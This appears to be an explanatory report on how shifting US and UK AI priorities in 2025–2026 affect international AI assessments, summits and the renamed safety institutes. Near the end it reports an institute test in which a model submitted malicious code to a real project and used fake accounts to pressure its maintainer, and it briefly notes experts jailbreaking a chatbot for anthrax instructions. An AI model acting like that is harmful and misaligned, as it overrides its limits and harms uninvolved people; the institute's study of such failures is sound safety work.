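# Changing government priorities since 2024 and the continuity of international AI assessments

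## What international AI assessments are and what they need from governments

International AI assessments are reports in which experts from many countries set out, for governments, what research has established about artificial intelligence and where researchers still disagree. The two main ones are the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned in 2023, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel), which the United Nations created in 2025. Both depend on governments for most of what they need to continue. In 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both backed the International AI Safety Report from the start, moved their AI policy away from "safety" and toward security, competitiveness and adoption. In February 2026 the United States withheld its support from the report and voted against appointing the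 UN Scientific Panel. Whether an assessment can continue after a sponsor changes its priorities depends on what that sponsor was supplying.

### What an assessment is

The term "assessment" has a fairly settled meaning in environmental science, where governments have commissioned assessments for decades. A committee of the US National Academies, which compared eight of them on subjects such as climate, ozone and biodiversity, defined assessments as "collective, deliberative processes by which experts review, analyze, and synthesize scientific knowledge" in response to what users need to know. The experts mostly do no new research. They read existing research, judge how reliable it is, and work out what it means for people making decisions. They also try to reach agreement. The committee thought this process could influence decisions as much as the finished report, provided the report's intended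 users took part.

An assessment has no legal force. The United Nations says its panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, and the British founders of the International AI Safety Report ruled out policy recommendations from the beginning.

Testing particular models is the job of national AI safety institutes, which several governments began to set up in 2023, rather than of international assessments. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes its job as evaluating advanced systems, carrying out safety research, and passing information between companies, researchers and governments. Its evaluations would examine, for instance, whether a model could deceive its operators or help someone acquire weapons. The institute would not regulate, certify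 any system as safe, or have a say over releases. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the early institutes shared three priorities (research, standards and cooperation) and that evaluations were central to all three. The institutes thus produce evidence about particular systems, and the experts who write an assessment weigh it against the rest of the literature. AISI also houses the staff who organise the International AI Safety Report.

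### Why the first sponsors wanted a report on safety

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (26 October 2023), the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made the case for what became the International AI Safety Report. He argued that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could help criminals with cyberattacks and fraud. In the most unlikely and extreme cases, he said, humanity could lose control of it. Governments lacked a shared understanding of these risks, and he argued that they could not hope to work together on them without one. He proposed a panel of experts nominated by countries, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that assesses climate science.

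A week later, 28 countries, including China and the United States, met with the European Union at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The next day, in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the summit's chair announced that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist from Montréal, would lead a report summarising existing research, in time for the next summit.

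Safety was not the sponsors' only motive in 2023. Sunak told the same audience that leadership in safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment, and ministers expected the new institute's work to make wider adoption easier. National security was another motive, and a reason why governments could not leave testing to the companies. But the sponsors all put understanding the dangers first and expected the economic gains to follow from it. A government that reverses this order has less reason to pay for a report on risks, even if it thinks the risks are just as real.

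In August 2024, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues pointed out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the report covered only risks, although many countries cared as much or more about benefits. They expected countries that wanted to build an AI industry, including China and France, to lose patience with a narrow focus on danger. They thought Britain and the United States might object if others diluted the discussion of risk, but that guess was out of date within about six months.

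The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of principles and procedures named after the report, gave the chair the final decision on scope, writers and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees would comment on drafts. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 for the Seoul summit and the first full edition on 29 January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 100 experts contributed, including nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They examined what general-purpose AI (systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks) can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist to reduce them. The second full edition came out in February 2026.

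The UN Scientific Panel came later and has a wider remit. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, created a panel of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They write one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, with the United States voting against, and they chose Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

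### Six things governments supply

Between them, governments give these assessments a mandate, money and staff, nominees, evidence, endorsement and an official audience.

The mandate is the formal decision that creates an assessment and sets what it covers and for how long. Without it, nobody has the authority to start the next edition. The UN Environment Programme set up a Global Biodiversity Assessment to serve the international convention on biodiversity, but the convention's members never authorised it. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) considers this probably the assessment's most significant weakness. By contrast, the foreign ministers of the eight Arctic countries ordered the Arctic Climate Impact Assessment themselves, which guaranteed it readers who wanted the result. Both AI mandates are short. The British rules of February 2024 provided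 for two publications and asked staff to explore options for anything after that. The General Assembly gave the UN Scientific Panel no guarantee beyond 2027, when the Assembly may decide whether the panel's terms of reference should continue.

An assessment needs money mainly for a secretariat, the staff who recruit writers, convene the reviewers, collate their comments and get the report out on time. If funding stops altogether, so do the meetings, review and publication. An assessment with too little money can continue, but with difficulty. The National Research Council committee found that a gap between mandate and funding was perhaps the most common weakness in assessments. An act of Congress mandated the US national assessment of climate impacts, but the work drew on agencies' existing budgets. Some regional teams got their money late, and the quality of the team reports varied as a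 result. The Arctic assessment had a related problem, because the agencies that had to fund it did not all support the work their ministers had ordered.

The UN Scientific Panel starts from a similar position. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. When a reporter at a UN press briefing said that no such resources existed, the Secretary-General replied that he was sure there would be many possibilities of finding funding. The International AI Safety Report has had more secure support so far, because Britain agreed to keep providing its secretariat until countries settle on a long-term international home.

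The experts whom governments nominate to the Expert Advisory Panel read drafts of the report and promote its findings at home. A member who still disagrees at the end can have the dissent printed in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's representative, for example, recorded a concern in the interim report that its tone was "excessively negative". In the July 2025 list of members, which the UK government published as *International AI Safety Report*, the entry for Australia reads "Awaiting nomination". While a seat is empty, the drafts get no comments from that country's nominee, and nobody has the job of taking the report back to its ministries. The writing still continues, because the chair decides the text.

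For the UN panel, by contrast, the Secretary-General drew up a list of 40 names from an open call, giving governments' nominations "due consideration". The call brought in more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. A country may therefore have citizens on the panel even if its government nominates nobody. But the General Assembly must appoint members before they can take their seats, so states collectively keep control over the panel that no single state has.

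Governments also contribute evidence, which is easier to overlook because the assessments draw on existing research. But someone has to produce that research, and much of the information about the newest models is held by the companies that build them. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of advanced systems took place within the leading firms and that outsiders could not verify the results. It also argued that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. The AI Security Institute now tests leading systems before their public release. If institutes like it stop testing or withhold their results, assessments have to rely more on what developers report about their own products. Even when governments were more supportive, their findings could help only after publication, because the first report, as Pouget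 and colleagues noted, relied on published sources and had no means of taking in classified or proprietary data.

Endorsement is a government's agreement to be named as a supporter of the finished assessment. For the International AI Safety Report, this commits a government to rather little. The second edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported its development (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The IPCC requires far more, since representatives of 195 member states approve its summary for policymakers line by line, in a cycle that typically takes five to seven years. The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation falls between the two. Governments send it data and review its drafts without approving them, and the General Assembly then adopts resolutions acknowledging the reports. If a government refuses to endorse the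 AI report, the text stays the same, but the report loses some of its value as evidence that countries competing over the technology share one account of the risks.

An official audience is a meeting or office that expects the report and has a use for it. The summits gave the first editions both readers and deadlines. The UN has built this link into its system by having its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI present an annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. The panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva, and its next report is due for the second, in New York in May 2027. If such meetings lapse or drop the subject, the authors can still publish, but delegations have no deadline for reading their reports.

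### Losing money, a name or attention

A government that turns away from an assessment does not have to withdraw all six at once. It may stop paying, refuse to be named, or stop reading the assessment, and the damage differs in each case. The three criteria that the National Academies committee used to judge assessments help describe the difference: credibility (whether experts trust the technical quality), legitimacy (whether users think the process treated them fairly) and salience (whether the findings address something decision-makers care about and reach them in time to be useful).

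Losing funding first harms the assessment process itself. Staff cut a round of review or can no longer pay for experts from poorer countries to take part, and credibility and legitimacy both suffer before outsiders notice much wrong. Of the three losses, this is the easiest to repair because another donor can pay for the same work. Experienced staff are harder to replace. Pouget and colleagues thought the British institute's expertise had significantly helped the first report and doubted that the UN could reproduce it.

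When a sponsoring government withdraws its endorsement, the loss is public and immediate. It mainly harms the assessment's legitimacy and may not affect its budget or text. Endorsements from other countries do not make up for the loss if the missing country is home to the companies that build the leading models. Pouget and colleagues held that the host of such a report had to at least attract the countries most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI. A government can damage an assessment's legitimacy just as easily if it never funded the work. The extent of the damage depends on the assessment's rules. A state that objects during line-by-line approval can delay an IPCC summary, but a state that declines to back the International AI Safety Report does not delay it.

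Lost attention is the hardest to detect. A ministry can keep paying for an assessment and remain a listed backer after its officials have stopped consulting the report. The committee found it difficult to separate even a successful assessment's effect on decisions from the effects of economics and politics, so a decline in influence may be very hard to see. One response is to adapt the assessment as its audience's priorities change. The bodies that authorised the ozone assessments changed their goals openly as the science developed, and the committee cited this as a model. It was much warier of sudden changes of focus and scope after a change of administration, which in its view could make an assessment lose salience, credibility and legitimacy together.

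## How government priorities changed in 2025 and 2026

The change began in Washington on January 20, 2025, when President Donald Trump returned to office and revoked his predecessor Joe Biden's main AI order, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". Biden had issued it two days before the Bletchley summit. Trump later reported the revocation to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

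Trump signed a replacement on 23 January, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It committed the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The word "safe" appears in it only once, in the title of Biden's order. Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that hindered the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. The order does not mention international bodies, but it gave officials a new test for any activity they inherited, and a shared assessment of risks does not obviously contribute to one country's dominance.

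### Paris, February 2025

France had its own reasons for moving the AI summit series away from safety, and it acted on them before Trump took office. It named its meeting the AI Action Summit. Laura Caroli of the Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, takes "action" to mean the adoption of AI. She thinks President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity and to attract investors. France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to about 100 people from 30 countries. France also announced €109 billion in investment commitments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that the Paris summit had a "very different energy" from the meetings at Bletchley and Seoul (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025).

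Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he began by telling the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not about AI safety. He then made four points:

- The administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" and make the United States other countries' preferred partner.
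- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool of censorship.
- AI policy would favour workers, whom he expected the technology to make more productive rather than replace.

He criticised the European Union's rules on online content and data protection, and warned the audience against buying subsidised technology from authoritarian states. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. Near the end he softened this a little, saying that not all concerns about safety would be dropped, "but focus matters". He did not mention the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition had come out less than two weeks before.

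The summit's declaration also did not mention the assessment that governments had just received. Its signatories set out six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, good jobs and environmental sustainability (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They launched a platform for public-interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and backed a network of observatories on its effects on work. On safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. The only specific risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". They did give political support to a future assessment by reaffirming their commitment to create the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which existed yet.

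Fifty-eight states signed, including China, India and France, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain did not. Peter Wildeford noted in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, which had also signed at Bletchley, did not sign either.

The British government gave its reasons immediately and repeated them five months later. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found that it offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions about national security. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

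Some doubted the government's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration, but the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributes the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet suggested nearly the opposite, that Britain might be defending what it had begun at Bletchley. The government's later conduct is reasonably consistent with its own account, since Twycross was still promising AI legislation that would fit "a broader global approach to AI security".

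The US government gave no official reasons, the Law Gazette reported, so accounts of its motives are second-hand. Caroli at CSIS passed on reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* during the summit that the United States had set conditions for the text: no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If that is right, only the condition on existential risk was met, because the final text covers energy and names the planned UN panel. Britain appears to have had a different objection, since it thought the declaration said too little about governance and security.

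Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had relegated discussion of the International AI Safety Report to a back room. Participants gave presentations on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city, which they had booked in a hurry. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, dismissed existential risk in the same terms. These accounts come from people who had wanted the summit to be about safety and were angry that it was not. But Caroli, who was more detached, described much the same scene. She saw Bengio at one side event after another and found safety "far from the center stage".

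France had not withdrawn from the report. When it came out, the French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, praised it in a UK government press release and said that such work should continue in the long term. The report was ready in time for the summit, but France, as host, did not give it an official audience, and the organisers had little use for it.

### The AI Action Plan, July 2025

The plan that Trump had ordered in January came out on 23 July 2025. Its introduction, which researchers at the Washington security think tank CNAS annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025), describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to the introduction, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

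One of the three parts of *America's AI Action Plan* concerns diplomacy. It calls for the government to drive adoption of American AI systems, hardware and standards throughout the world, and to turn the country's lead into "an enduring global alliance" while stopping adversaries from free-riding on it. A section titled "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" follows one on exports to allies.

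That heading seems to require staying in such bodies, since a government cannot outvote anyone on a committee it has left. But it presents them as places where states compete for influence. An international assessment works only if its participants, including rivals, accept that experts can describe the evidence without serving one side. A government that expects China to influence UN bodies has a reason to distrust a scientific panel appointed by the General Assembly, even if the panel's experts are good and its reports are accurate.

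China published its own Global AI Governance Action Plan three days later, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*. PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* reports that China proposed a framework based in the United Nations, with international coordination on risk testing, incident response and transparency. This put the two countries with the most advanced models in dispute over the UN's role in AI, a month before the General Assembly settled the terms of its panel.

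### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. According to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the stated aim was to move the conversation toward "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth, and panels discussed how to spread the use of AI in finance, healthcare and agriculture. India was the first developing country to host, and it admitted about 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

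Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. He told the other governments that the United States "totally reject[s] global governance of AI". Most of his speech was a sales pitch, more accommodating than Vance's. He offered American chips and models as a way for countries to achieve "strategic autonomy" and control their own AI, along with new programmes to finance exports and send technical volunteers abroad. He also said that both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks were necessary, by which he meant national ones.

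The United States then endorsed the summit's declaration, as did China, the European Union and the rest of the G7, including Britain. Counts of the endorsing countries and organisations range from 89 to 92. The declaration relies on "voluntary" and "non-binding" cooperation. Brookings took the American signature as a sign that the administration might accept soft commitments while rejecting binding rules and new international institutions.

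The declaration's omissions may have made it easier to sign. In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis found it striking that the governments mentioned neither the new UN Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue due in July. IAPS noted that the declaration also did not mention frontier AI (the most capable models) or its risks. The declaration does describe secure and trustworthy AI as a foundation for public trust, but safety had become a condition for adoption rather than a subject in its own right.

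The companies' promises changed in the same direction. At Seoul in 2024, AI developers promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded those limits. At New Delhi, they promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Several of the companies had never published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, so the loss was smaller than it looks.

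Bengio presented the second edition of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi. Switzerland will host the next summit, in 2027.

### Pax Silica, June 2026

Four months later, on 25 and 26 June 2026, the United States hosted the second summit of Pax Silica in Washington. The US State Department launched this initiative in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, critical minerals and other things that AI depends on. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States and 34 other nations signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership at the summit, committing them to a pro-growth approach. Ten new partners, including Germany and the European Union, also joined Pax Silica, bringing its membership to 24.

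The statement shows that the administration will sign an international agreement on AI that it has drafted around its own priorities, with partners it has chosen. Experts who discussed the initiative for Brookings in July doubted that it had much to offer yet, because it had no public roadmap and little money for its ambitions. Meanwhile, China was gathering signatures for its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries had signed by late July, none of them Western.

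### The case for the change, and its critics

Supporters' first argument for the new priorities is economic growth. Vance compared AI to the steam engine and argued that the gains would never come if regulation deterred people from taking risks. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed his speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the principle that developers should be free to try things without first proving them harmless. Vance also said that those who most want safety regulation are very often established companies, and that politicians should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the companies' market share.

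Rivalry with China makes delay look riskier. If the leading country sets the world's standards, as the Action Plan argues, then pausing for caution would let an authoritarian competitor set them. Vance said such regimes had already used AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda.

The sovereignty argument appeals to many more governments. Countries without large AI industries fear that others will shut them out of the technology, and rules written by the leading countries can look like one more barrier. In the consultations before the first Global Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most other groups ranked safety first. But those who invoke sovereignty disagree about what it means. To India it meant building its own models, to France independence from a few powerful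 firms, and to Kratsios local control over American technology.

Finally, some supporters of the change doubt that the gravest risks are real, or at least that they deserve so much attention. Bouverot took this position, and people with no commercial stake partly share it. The Oxford Institute's ethicists regretted that the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, but they welcomed its shift from existential threats to human rights, sustainability and work.

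Critics thought that governments had stopped preparing just as the danger was growing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Transformer that failing to address catastrophic risk in the Paris declaration was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and expected AI to match human abilities by about 2027. Ó hÉigeartaigh worried that competing states would each neglect safety for fear of falling behind, and that none could fix this alone. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned in the BBC's report that Britain was risking its hard-won credibility on AI safety.

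Defenders of the new priorities reply that the emphasis has changed but the concern about safety remains. Vance's "focus matters" is one version of this argument. Altman gave another in Paris, suggesting that excitement about AI might itself motivate people to work out how to make it safe. Brookings pointed to some evidence that supports them: in April 2025 the White House budget office directed federal agencies to prioritize AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, advised against returning the next summit to Bletchley's agenda. He preferred a separate process limited to the security risks of the most advanced models, which he thought the United States could more easily accept.

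This reply is a good answer to the charge that governments no longer care about danger. It is a weaker answer to Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about racing, because a government that tests models at home and keeps the results to itself does not reassure its rivals. The argument that the risks are speculative has also become much less convincing. By July 2026 the UN Scientific Panel was reporting that the length of software tasks AI agents could handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. None of this addresses Vance's suspicion of large companies, but his argument is about regulation, and an assessment that makes no policy recommendations offers established firms little protection.

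### Three movements, not one

It is common to describe all this as a single retreat from AI safety, but governments were making three different moves:

- A move toward security narrows a government's concern to threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and hostile states.
- A move toward competitiveness puts growth, investment and adoption ahead of precaution.
- A move away from multilateral bodies means declining to work through the UN and similar forums that are open to most countries.

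These shifts threaten assessments in different ways. A government that cares most about security may still want evidence about dangerous capabilities, though it may prefer to keep its own findings secret. If governments turn to competitiveness, an assessment is likely to lose attention before it loses funding. It may lose endorsements or a mandate if they turn against multilateral bodies, regardless of what the experts have written.

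Britain shifted its AI priorities toward security and competitiveness but stayed in the multilateral forums. It refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which Downing Street explained as a matter of balancing "opportunity and security", and removed "Safety" from its AI institute's name within days of the summit. It kept the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report and joined the New Delhi declaration a year later.

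France's priorities shifted only toward competitiveness. DW reported that Macron told the Paris summit he too wanted to cut red tape, though he thought people would trust AI only with some regulation. The text he sponsored supported the United Nations but contained little on national security, which was Britain's complaint. The European Union has since followed a similar course. In 2026 it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months and joined Pax Silica. At the Global Dialogue in July, its representative still argued for a credible and independent scientific baseline. China, which competes with the United States more directly than anyone else, has made support for the UN part of its strategy.

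Security and competitiveness can also conflict within one government. In mid-2026 the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. According to Tanner and colleagues, many Pax Silica signatories then wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to the most advanced American models. Persuading other countries to build their public services with American AI is difficult if the US government may hold back the next version.

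The United States is the only government that turned away from multilateral bodies in this period, and it also made the other two moves. Without another case to compare, it is unclear whether its distrust of the UN on AI comes from the contest with China or from a wider dislike of international organisations. There is evidence for both. The Action Plan ties the issue to Chinese influence, but the administration has also criticised multilateral organisations in general and left several that have nothing to do with AI.

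American policy has become fairly stable in 2026. Trump's June executive order asks developers to voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models, mainly for security. Abroad, the administration promotes American exports and prefers coalitions that it leads. It still takes some part in United Nations discussions on AI, and sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

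The administration's stated objection to global governance does not fully explain its choices. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration but refused to sign the Paris declaration, although neither is binding. It also voted against appointing the UN Scientific Panel, which has no power to make rules. Whether a text or body gives the United Nations a continuing role in AI may better explain these decisions. Signatories reaffirmed such a role in the Paris declaration but left it out of the New Delhi one. If so, an assessment that avoids policy advice could still face American opposition, and much would depend on which institution it belongs to.

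## The renaming of the British and American institutes

The new priorities soon affected the national institutes whose tests provide evidence for assessments. Between February and December 2025, the British institute, the American institute and the international network they both belong to all removed "safety" from their names. For assessment writers, the names matter less than what the institutes tested and published afterwards.

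### London, February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government press release that accompanied his speech. The OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, dates the renaming to January and attributes it to a broader mandate covering both safety and security. The press release is the better authority on both points, since in it the government promised that the institute's focus would be "clearer than ever", which does not suggest a broader mandate.

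The government said the new name would reflect the institute's concern with serious risks that have security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and look for ways to stop people using AI to make images of child abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise.

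Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle told members in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. This slightly overstates the continuity. When the government founded the institute in 2023, it asked the staff to develop the "sociotechnical infrastructure" needed to understand AI's risks. Sociotechnical research looks at how a system works among the people and organisations that use it. Kyle's statement used the same word to describe the research on bias that he said belonged elsewhere.

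In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely and responsibly. He had also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

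Unlike the press release, the letter also covers the risk that harm might come from AI models themselves and not only from people misusing them. Kyle cited this possibility from the first International AI Safety Report, which was then less than a month old. He wrote that Britain must not ignore such risks. He thus relied on the report to keep this central question in the institute's remit after taking "safety" out of its name.

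Kyle had been more optimistic in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised growth and new jobs, though he added that none of it was possible unless Britain could mitigate the risks. The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

### Washington, June 2025

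Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Lutnick openly broke with the earlier approach, whereas Kyle had presented his change as a clarification.

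Testing continued under the new name. CAISI stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Its staff were to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the old institute as an office for understanding AI's risks and offering guidance on reducing them. It reports that the new one would focus more on the potential of commercial systems while still evaluating their safety and vulnerabilities.

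Several of the tasks on the department's list have to do with rivalry and trade:

- CAISI would assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and the state of international competition.
- It would look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems.
- It would represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.
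- It would work with another part of NIST to ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards.

The department did not say it was dropping any topics, so this can only be inferred from what its statement omits. "Safety" appears only in the institute's old name, and the list of tasks does not mention bias or discrimination. Evaluators are to focus on "demonstrable risks", including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That wording could exclude dangers that researchers expect but have not yet demonstrated, such as loss of human control.

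Americans who followed the institute disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, and credited bipartisan, industry and public support. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, an opinion piece published a month later, Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

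MacKenzie is right about the testing, and Carvao is right about its purpose. An evaluation of a model's hacking skills may be just as accurate when the institute running it also has orders to fight foreign regulation, but readers in other countries will find it harder to trust, especially if it compares an American model with a Chinese one. The British institute did not receive such orders. CAISI can still supply usable evidence for an international assessment, but the assessment's writers have more reason to check it against results from elsewhere.

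### The international network, December 2025

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. According to the AI Security Institute, they are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member.

In early December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported the change on 8 December in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator.

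This explanation is vague. A simpler one is that two of the network's leading members had stopped calling themselves safety institutes, and one of them belonged to an administration that disliked the term. The new name also describes work that governments can do together without agreeing on its purpose. Better measurement can make AI safer, but it can also help a company sell its products or a ministry choose among them.

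That may be why the United States stayed. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, where members and industry representatives discussed automated evaluations, which are tests that software runs on a model with little human involvement. NIST reported a "preliminary consensus", which it said reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including draft guidance on such tests. The meeting was a qualified multilateral success, two months before the United States withheld its support from the International AI Safety Report. But the network is small and technical, it does not belong to the United Nations, and the American institute strongly influenced the results.

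Shared methods would make assessments easier to write because experts could compare the institutes' results, though such methods would not require any institute to publish its results.

### Did the British institute's work change?

Kyle's claim that the institute's work would stay the same can be checked against its later output. In December 2025, ten months after the renaming, the institute published its Frontier AI Trends Report, which compiled findings about the most capable models. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*, one of the main results was that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do.

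More tests followed in 2026. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan cites results that the institute published in May. The length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most recent models were well above that trend. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a feature from the same month, opens with four of the institute's experts tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax.

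All of this would have suited the old name as well as the new one, since the founders had already planned in 2023 to test whether models could help with weapons. Alignment, or whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, is a more revealing subject because an institute concerned only with criminals and hostile states could easily neglect it.

AISI continued to study alignment after it was renamed. In July 2026, during one of the institute's own tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute published its analysis in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers had replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, although when asked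 separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

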